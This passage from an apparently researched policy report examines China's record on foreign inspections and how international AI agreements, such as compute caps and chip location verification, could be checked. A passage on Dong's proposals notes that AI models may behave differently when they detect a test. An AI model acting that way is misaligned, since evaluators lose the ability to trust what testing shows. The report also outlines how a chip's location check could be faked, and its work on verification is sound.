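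The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks from September, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*. They examined work by KPMG's mainland affiliate and PwC's Hong Kong affiliate, including audits of state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. Hong Kong is Chinese territory but has its own courts and laws, so the inspectors could read a mainland auditor's files without working on the mainland. The mainland's strict quarantine rules may have been an equally important reason for choosing Hong Kong.

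On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time, which it called "historic and unprecedented", and withdrew the 2021 determination (PCAOB, 2022). Its inspectors had found numerous deficiencies in the auditors' work, which suggests that they saw more than files chosen to impress them. However, the finding of complete access came from a test of two firms over a few months, and the PCAOB had an interest in reporting success after such a long dispute.

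In its fact sheet, the PCAOB credits the 2020 law with giving it the leverage to secure access. The timing supports this. The American demand and China's claim to sovereignty had hardly changed in more than a decade, but refusal now threatened the listings of more than 200 companies. Chinese leaders also had reason to settle in 2022 because share prices had fallen sharply and they wanted to reassure investors, though fear of delisting under the law was one cause of that fall.

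### Access to auditors in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB reviews its access every year, according to a December 2022 statement that CCH reproduces, and China could face a new determination if it stopped cooperating. Two weeks after the PCAOB found that it had full access, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

In July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong auditor, over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The firm and its only partner agreed to a permanent bar and a $75,000 fine. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) quotes the outgoing chair, Erica Williams, citing the case as an example of the board using its "unique access" to Chinese auditors. A foreign regulator therefore went beyond reading files and punished an auditor on Chinese territory, though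 with the auditor's agreement.

American officials became more sceptical the following year. SEC chair Paul Atkins told the Senate Banking Committee in February 2026 that oversight of Chinese auditors would be one of the main issues for the PCAOB's new leaders, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). They would examine whether access was "robust". Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reports that the review would include suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Inspectors can have complete access on paper but find it less useful in practice, for instance if documents arrive late or staff have been coached before an interview. Atkins announced the review without presenting evidence that China had done either.

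In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first such visit to the mainland by a head of the regulator. The Americans insisted that they would not lower their inspection standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) interprets the trip as an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement. The Shanghai inspection shows that by then the work was no longer confined to Hong Kong.

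### The WHO's second study of COVID-19 origins

The World Health Organization (WHO) had much less leverage when it asked for access to laboratories in Wuhan. It had already sent an international team there in early 2021 for the first phase of a study into the origins of COVID-19. The team worked with Chinese scientists, visited markets that had sold live animals, and concluded that the virus had most likely passed from bats to people through another animal and that a laboratory leak was highly unlikely. Critics accused the team of giving in to its hosts, and the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, later acknowledged a "premature push" to dismiss the laboratory theory.

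On 16 July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of its study of COVID-19's origins, which included audits of laboratories and markets in Wuhan. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, also asked China for raw data from the first days of the outbreak. Six days later Zeng Yixin, a vice minister at China's National Health Commission, said it was "impossible for us to accept such an origin-tracing plan". He dismissed the laboratory theory as a rumour that ran counter to common sense and science (Moritsugu, *China won't accept WHO's second phase plan to study COVID-19 origins*, 2021) and said the proposal had taken him by surprise (DW, *China slams WHO's 'arrogance' over COVID probe*, 2021).

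Chinese officials gave other reasons too. Global Times' *China says 'no' to US smears over COVID-19* quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called the plan deeply politicised and lacking in scientific principles. Liang Wannian, who had led the Chinese side of the first study, wanted the next one to focus on animals, and Zeng wanted it extended to other countries. Chinese spokespeople had also called for an investigation of an American military laboratory, although few scientists took seriously the idea that the virus came from there.

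China objected that the plan was unfair and unscientific, and that it singled China out. None of these arguments relied directly on sovereignty. The complaint about politics had some basis, since the United States was pressing for the investigation and most experts considered a laboratory leak unlikely. But an audit was a sensible way to test the leak theory, because laboratory records could show which viruses the scientists had been studying. By refusing, China gave up its best chance to support its denial with evidence outsiders could trust.

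China submitted its own proposals to the WHO in writing and said it would continue its own research, but the two sides never agreed on terms for the audits. The WHO's rules oblige members to share information about outbreaks but give it no right to enter a laboratory, so it could not insist on the audits. It later set up a new expert group, which reported in June 2025 that China had still not provided much of the information the group wanted, including details of the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety. The group thought the evidence favoured an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory leak.

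### What separates acceptance from refusal

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that could explain China's decisions.

| Case | Equal treatment | Agreed procedure | What China could protect | Price of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Same rules for all members | Treaty | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | Limits on chemical trade | Accepted; 701 inspections by end of 2024 |
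| Nuclear safeguards | Lighter terms, for nuclear powers only | Agreement and protocol with the IAEA | Military sites and others left off its list | Low | Accepted; protocol in force since 2002 |
| Nuclear test ban | Same rules for all members | Treaty; 30 of 51 votes to inspect | Sensitive sites unrelated to testing | Blame for blocking the treaty | Signed in 1996 but not ratified |
| Company audits | US law applies to all countries; protocol reciprocal | Protocol of August 2022 | Very little, by the American account | Delisting of over 200 companies | Refused for over a decade, then accepted |
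| COVID-19 origins | Laboratory audits only in Wuhan | None | Not settled | Criticism | Refused |

Equal treatment only partly explains why China accepts some foreign inspections. The PCAOB inspected auditors in many countries, so China could have had the same treatment as others during the years it refused. China also accepted nuclear safeguards on better terms than most countries receive. Beijing seems to resist being treated worse than other major powers, which is how it saw the plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan.

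Every inspection China accepted followed an agreed procedure. This is partly true by definition, since a government that admits inspectors has normally agreed to something first. The terms China fought for are more informative. In the test ban talks, it wanted to require more votes to start an inspection and to allow more time to clear up a suspicion. In the audit protocol, it wanted its own regulators to hand over the papers and attend the interviews. In both cases, it sought some control over how foreign inspectors gained access, even though it could not decide everything they would see.

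Limits on what inspectors see mattered most where military secrets were at stake. They cannot explain why China accepted the audit agreement, which gave the Americans complete work papers. China may have considered those files less sensitive than it had claimed, particularly as some large state companies were delisting from New York. If so, its earlier appeals to state secrets were partly a bargaining position, and similar appeals in other fields may be too. A government negotiating with China cannot easily tell in advance whether such an appeal is a bargaining position, because only Chinese officials know what is in the files.

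The evidence is strongest for the influence of penalties for refusing, because China's position in the audit dispute can be compared before and after the penalty increased. But the threat worked under favourable conditions. American officials could carry it out without Chinese help, Chinese companies valued what they stood to lose, and the law set out exactly what China had to do to avoid the penalty. Threatening penalties to gain access to sites that Beijing considers vital to its defence might only harden its refusal. The test ban talks also show that China sometimes gives way without an economic threat, as it did over national intelligence after the other side changed its position on the vote.

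The WHO plan met almost none of the conditions, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Its purpose also differed from that of chemical and audit inspections. Inspectors visit a chemical plant because it is on a list, and an audit inspection mainly puts the accounting firm's reputation at risk. The auditors in Wuhan would have been testing an accusation that could have made the Chinese state responsible for a pandemic. China has little experience hosting inspections that begin with such an accusation. The closest example is the first phase of the WHO's origins study in early 2021, which China accepted as joint work with its own scientists.

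## The 2025 dispute over tracking functions in Nvidia chips

Chemical-weapons inspectors and American audit regulators had to travel to China or Hong Kong, but a computer abroad could check an AI chip's location over the internet. In May 2025 American legislators proposed requiring such checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Less than three months later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips. The summons is the clearest case so far of China objecting to a device that could also help verify an AI agreement.

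### How the delay of a reply limits distance

Location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular version that uses "landmark servers", trusted computers at known locations. A server sends the chip a request, preferably signed so that the chip answers only trusted servers. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, proving which chip answered. The server then measures how long the exchange took.

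If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip can be at most about 1,500 km away, because light travels about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually closer still, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays.

A slow reply proves very little, since a nearby chip can also reply slowly. The method therefore needs a server near the chip's supposed location. If an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, a server in that city might get a reply within 5 milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre, so the faster reply rules Shenzhen out. Using several servers can narrow the area further. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds;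 Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

The weak point is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, which would arouse suspicion but not reveal where the chip had gone.

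### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal responded to smuggling. According to Transformer, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the time that there was no evidence of diversion.

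Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House a week later, according to Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Under Cotton's text, the Commerce Department would

- require location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law;
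- make licensed exporters report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or undergone tampering;
- have the power to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user;
- study further mechanisms with the Defense Department and require any they found suitable.

The last item went well beyond locating chips. It directed the two departments to examine "workload verification", or checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Remotely disabling a smuggled chip would be one such modification. The bill ordered only a study of this, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a tracking function might be followed by a way to switch chips off.

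### The summons over the H20

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling it to China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and hand over supporting documents, according to an AP report in Fortune (2025).

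Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice. The CAC said it was suspicious because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. The CAC did not name the experts or identify a flaw in the H20. It was therefore objecting mainly to what Washington might require in future.

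The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but no particular articles. Geopolitechs points to a provision in each that lets officials summon a company when they discover a significant risk and order it to remove that risk. A summons is not a penalty, and the fines that might follow were trivial for Nvidia, at no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review was a more serious prospect. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

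The translated notice does not mention sovereignty. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives the stated aim as protecting Chinese users' data and network security. The objection still follows the doctrine closely. In its 2020 data initiative, China asked companies not to put backdoors in their products, and a chip that reports from a Chinese data centre to the US government would give a foreign state access to equipment in China without Chinese permission. Many governments would investigate a foreign product on the same suspicion, as the United States did with Chinese telecommunications equipment.

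### Nvidia's denial and the advice to Chinese companies

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It expanded on this reply in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. The company cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the official backdoor undermined users' trust. Nvidia argued that a hidden control in a chip would attract hackers. It did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to run and can control.

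The denial is a stronger response to the charge of remote shutdown than to the charge of tracking. According to Transformer, modern Nvidia chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and researchers have used this feature to demonstrate location checks on the H100, a more powerful chip. Software that the owner installs can handle the remaining steps. A chip without a backdoor could therefore still be easy to locate if its operator cooperated.

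On 21 July, before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. By 12 August the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, by both state enterprises and private companies.

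Security was probably not the only motive. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and Bessent and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had just given it another reason by describing the H20 as a "fourth-generation" product whose sale could slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the chip rose sharply in China after these remarks. The notices do not show which motive mattered more, because a real fear of backdoors and a wish to help Huawei would both lead to the same advice.

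### The bill and China's position by late 2026

The American bill became more flexible as it advanced. In July 2025, a draft amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee listed on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to checking the chip electronically. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, whereas the sponsors' statement in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* presents location verification as a requirement. The two accounts are compatible if companies must verify where their chips are but can do so through site visits.

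American critics still shared part of Beijing's concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that compulsory location checks would create new weaknesses in the systems that use the chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that the text "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the law as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions. A company could still add one, and Congress could still require one later. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has announced a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Such a rule would make the Chinese fear of remote control much more realistic.

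By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but the act was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes a requirement for either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" on advanced chips sent abroad.

On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The program reads data from the servers without changing anything and sends it to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that it uses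 communication delays to judge location. American export officials can use the results in audits, and Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software is not a backdoor, because customers know it is there. But in 2025 Nvidia had defended monitoring that the user controls, and these customers must now accept the software to keep buying.

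The requirement may matter less inside China than in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it had a licence to export there, and has told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. Chinese customers had evidently not stopped buying altogether, despite the official warnings, since Eastland also reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. A location check detects smuggling by showing that a chip is no longer in Malaysia or Singapore. When software reports from a Malaysian data centre, the territorial authority at stake, if any, is Malaysia's.

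China's protests in 2026 were therefore more about access to chips than about tracking. In April its commerce ministry criticised several House export-control bills for stretching the concept of national security too far, according to Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact*. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that in November a foreign ministry spokesperson called new American limits on remote access to chips "long-arm jurisdiction". The new rule required licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*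 (2026).

Beijing was thus complaining that it could not buy the best American chips after warning its companies against a weaker one. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want foreign chips that contain no foreign controls. They suggest that the 2025 warnings were not a final decision to do without Nvidia.

### Export control, surveillance and mutual agreement

The same signed reply can serve different purposes. An export official could use it to check whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there. An intelligence agency could collect replies from thousands of chips, match them with customers' names, and learn where a rival is building its largest AI systems or which laboratories work for its army. Two governments that had agreed to keep their AI chips in declared data centres could use the replies to check each other's compliance.

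These uses differ in who may query the chip, who keeps the data, and what they can do with it. The American bill would allow a record of every chip's location and user, which would help catch smugglers, but an intelligence agency would also want such a record. An agreement might need much less information. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in the fact that a chip could reveal only its general location. The governments could program the system to report only whether a chip is in its declared region.

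### Imposed and jointly designed devices

When one side designs the device and makes the other accept it, the country that hosts the chip has to trust hardware it cannot fully verify. Chinese engineers could take an H20 apart and examine its software, but failing to find a backdoor would not prove that there is none. Nvidia might also add functions in a later update. Nvidia cannot settle this with a promise, because it must obey American law and Congress can change that law.

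A jointly designed device could reduce these doubts. Engineers from both countries would agree on what the chip may report and examine the circuits and software before production. They could open chips picked at random from finished batches to confirm the factory had followed the design. Each government would run some of the landmark servers, and neither could change the software alone. China applied the same idea in the test ban talks when it proposed internationally owned satellites.

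Even with joint design, a skilled manufacturer might hide a flaw from foreign examiners, and examiners who understood the device well would be better able to cheat it. A device on declared chips also cannot reveal undeclared ones, so Scher and Thiergart want governments to account for chips from the factory onwards. China's own chips would have to be accounted for in the same way as Nvidia's.

Nobody offered China a reciprocal arrangement in 2025. The bill covered chips exported from the United States and gave the records to the US Commerce Department. Chinese officials would have had no right to check chips in the United States or help design the mechanism. The CAC's reaction is evidence of how China treats a one-sided mechanism, but it is little evidence of how China would treat a reciprocal one. China also had little to lose by refusing. The threat of delisting had led it to change its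 position in the audit dispute, but in July 2025 the United States was already withholding its best chips, and Beijing had its own reasons for steering buyers towards Huawei.

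## Which AI safety commitments the doctrine allows

AI safety commitments could range from a joint statement to an international body with the power to stop a company from training a model. China has accepted several of the least demanding commitments, and no government has publicly asked it to accept the most demanding. Cyber sovereignty rules out few of them, because a government can consent to almost any check. But the more access outsiders have to Chinese equipment and records, the more Beijing will want to decide who gets that access and what they may see.

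### Seven kinds of commitment

The table ranks commitments by the access they give outsiders, starting with the least.

| Commitment | What crosses the border | Who decides | Can the state refuse after signing? | China so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Only the text | Each government interprets it | Yes | Accepted, as at Bletchley and in the pledge on nuclear weapons |
| Incident notification | A warning, with what the other side needs to protect itself | The government that sends it | Largely, because the published texts do not define an incident | Accepted in September 2026 |
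| Exchange of test methods | Test tasks, scoring and conditions | Each side's testers | Yes, test by test | No public promise; did not sign the 2024 Seoul statement |
| National self-reporting | The state's own figures on chips, training runs or test results | The agreement sets the questions and the state answers them | Not openly, though it could leave things out | Accepted for chemical plants; nothing similar for AI |
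| Remote or hardware monitoring | Chip locations, possibly a summary of use | Whoever designs the device and holds the data | It could disconnect the device, but others would notice | Objected to possible tracking in Nvidia chips; hosts test-ban monitoring stations |
| On-site inspection | Chip counts, logs and whatever else inspectors notice | Inspectors, within agreed limits | Only for what the agreement protects | Accepted for chemicals, some nuclear sites and audits; refused for laboratories in Wuhan |
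| A body that can halt training | Enough detail to judge a training run | The body's members | Only with a veto or by withdrawing | No known request |

Under self-reporting and everything above it in the table, Chinese officials would compile all the information that leaves the country. Under monitoring and inspection, outsiders would collect the evidence themselves, which makes those commitments intrusive. The order is approximate, since a device that reports every hour may reveal more than an escorted inspector who counts chips once a year.

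China is still agreeing to new principles with other countries. In November 2026, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a joint statement with the Netherlands that supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. Such principles are easy to support until they slow military operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

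An exchange of test methods could also be very modest. When the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue in May 2026, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested sharing experience of AI's effects on society, such as those on youth employment, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Discussing employment would be useful, but it would not help either government judge whether a model is dangerous.

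China has the most room to go further on self-reporting. Each government could declare how many AI chips it has in data centres above a certain size and list its largest training runs. American officials could compare the Chinese figures with Nvidia's sales records, though those records would miss smuggled chips and chips made by Huawei. The figures would be less reliable than China's chemical declarations, which are backed up by visits, but reporting them would satisfy every part of the sovereignty doctrine. China apparently did not include even a duty to self-report in the WAICO treaty.

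### Checking a cap on training

The need for access becomes clearer with an example. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. An American order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that level. The time it takes to reach the cap is

cap ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed used).

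A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It reaches the cap after 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, it would reach the cap in about 29 days.

Two data centres that look alike in satellite photos may contain very different numbers of chips. With a reliable count, inspectors can calculate the minimum time the chips would need to reach the cap. Even at full speed, 10,000 chips would need at least about 116 days.

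The count does not show what the chips were doing. In a year, 100,000 chips at 40 percent use perform more than twelve times as many operations as the cap allows for one model, but all of that work could be legal if the operator used the chips to answer users' questions or train many small models. Inspectors therefore also need records from inside the data centre that show how the operator divided the work.

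Scher and Thiergart describe a verification method in which the operator keeps a register of the chips' activities and outsiders test whether it is accurate. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Large data centres need more complete registers because a forbidden run takes up a smaller share of their work. In the example, it takes up 79 percent of a year's work for 10,000 chips but only 8 percent for 100,000, so a register missing a tenth of the larger centre's work could hide a violation.

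Inspectors would also have to know about other sites. Ten data centres with 10,000 chips each could finish a joint training run in about 29 days if they lost no time exchanging data. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government trying to cheat would spread out its training this way, so they think even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

Limiting operations also limits danger imperfectly, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. Partly for this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes much lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt development of AI far more intelligent than people. Their draft would ban new training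 runs above 10²⁴ operations and would require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The 10,000 chips in the example would reach the banned level in less than three days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would prevent Chinese companies from training another model on that scale.

The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The limit is effective because 16 chips as fast as those in the example would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so inspections could extend to universities and medium-sized companies.

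### Limiting what inspectors see

Usage records can reveal much more than whether a company is complying. A list of jobs shows which projects the company considers most important, and the code shows how it trains its models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model.

Limits on the connections between chips would keep most of this hidden. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group can answer users' questions with very little outside traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones beyond it. Inspectors would check the wiring and make sure nobody changed it, without seeing any code. The same wiring would also hinder permitted training that needs more than one group.

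Measuring power consumption would be even less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably identify a forbidden run that a government was trying to disguise. They also consider having the operator declare what a job did and a verifier rerun part of it to see whether the results match. The rerun would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trusted to keep the code and data secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

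A more automatic method would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and confirm that they match without revealing the contents. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But some versions would also control which chips can communicate with each other. This resembles the remote control that China's internet regulator feared in Nvidia's H20, so Beijing would have good reason to insist on joint design.

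Governments may want to test each other's models as well as count operations. The tester and the developer could run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved. The test could produce a score without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. The tester would still need proof that the tested model is the one the developer uses in practice. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a capable state, and that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

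Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to yield useful evidence under many kinds of agreement. Neither requires new technology, but an engineer who answered a foreign inspector honestly might break China's broad secrecy laws. The 2022 audit agreement, which allowed such interviews, is a partial precedent.

Most of the technical methods need years of development, but inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is awkward for China, because an agreement reached soon would need the most intrusive checks. Less intrusive methods could be ready later, but inspectors would then have more chips to find.

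### A body with the power to halt training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe what the most demanding commitment might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The coalition would approve medium-sized training runs, monitor them and forbid larger ones. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips, and members could use challenge inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until better devices made some visits unnecessary.

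This conflicts with cyber sovereignty mainly by limiting China's authority at home, since a Chinese company would need an international body's permission for work that Chinese law allowed. But China would help run that body, and as one of only two initial council members, it would have far more influence than its single vote gives it in the UN General Assembly.

The arrangement would contradict China's calls for equal participation by all states and its criticism of exclusive "small circles", because most countries would have no seat on the council. China might still accept it, as it accepted the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

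The coalition's treatment of countries that refused to join poses a harder problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest sanctioning them and, if necessary, disrupting their AI development. China would then be helping to interfere in other states' technology policy. It could avoid part of this conflict with its doctrine by working through the Security Council, whose enforcement measures may override domestic jurisdiction. The plan remains hypothetical, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

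### Chinese support for verification

Some Chinese experts openly favour verification. Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that governments are wrong to think they must rebuild trust before they can cooperate. Dong, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, points out that Cold War rivals practised arms control without trusting each other, relying on seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections.

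Dong proposes testing AI models independently before release and keeping tamper-resistant records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm that something happened without seeing the model's weights or data. Because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, Dong wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

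Dong also repeats the common Chinese complaint that Washington uses safety terms to protect American companies and justify export controls. The article shows that a Chinese expert can argue for outside checks without giving up Beijing's criticism of the United States. Designing those checks jointly also fits China's claim to an equal say. But Dong does not ask China to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

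Chinese and Western scientists have also made joint recommendations. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), lists statements from four IDAIS meetings held in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between 2023 and 2025. In Beijing, the scientists recommended "red lines" that AI development should not cross. In Venice, they called AI safety a global public good and asked for independent research on verification. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements.

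Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It credits the conferences with influencing several arms control treaties. But the Pugwash scientists could not conclude a treaty themselves, and Yao's signature likewise does not commit China to anything.

Yao does have some access to policymaking. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. MIRI campaigns for an international halt, so it has a reason to look for encouraging statements. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began raising concerns in the late 2010s. They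 now have an institution, but there is no sign that they have persuaded China's leaders to accept foreign checks.

Official Chinese texts are more reserved. In their 2026 speeches in Shanghai and Wuzhen, Xi and Li did not propose that one state verify another's AI, and the texts that set up the US–China dialogue that September do not propose it either. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which Xi, Putin and Trump issued in Shenzhen in November, does not mention AI or verification. China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics uses the word "verifiable", but to describe a quality that developers should give their systems.

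Some official texts from these two years mention verification, but they either concern other subjects, as in China's white paper on arms control, or come from other governments, as with the American chip bill.

### Washington's rejection of international control

The United States rejects international control of AI more openly than China does. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He repeated the point at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying that AI governance "must be local" because it should focus on the needs and interests of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the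 India AI Impact Summit*).

A Chinese diplomat could use almost the same argument to defend "national conditions". The two governments differ mainly over the UN. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, again called the UN the main channel three days after the White House announced the US–China dialogue. But China has not proposed that the UN have inspectors, so the disagreement has had little effect on who may examine a model.

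Washington is still willing to work with chosen partners. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but criticises "burdensome regulations". According to Basu, the plan's diplomatic aims are limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The G7 took a similarly selective approach in the summer of 2026 when it invited AI executives to meet its leaders in France, while the UN convened all its members in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

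The United States can still make a bilateral agreement with China. It proposed an incident channel to China after rejecting global governance. It could also offer mutual inspections without giving an international body any authority, as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes disagreement over the UN's role as an obstacle to cooperation, but still recommends bilateral steps, including official talks on military AI.

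### Four explanations for China's reluctance

China's reluctance to accept outside checks on AI could come from its doctrine, its wish to catch up, its fear of espionage, or the lack of a reciprocal American offer. These explanations overlap, but each would lead China to behave differently.

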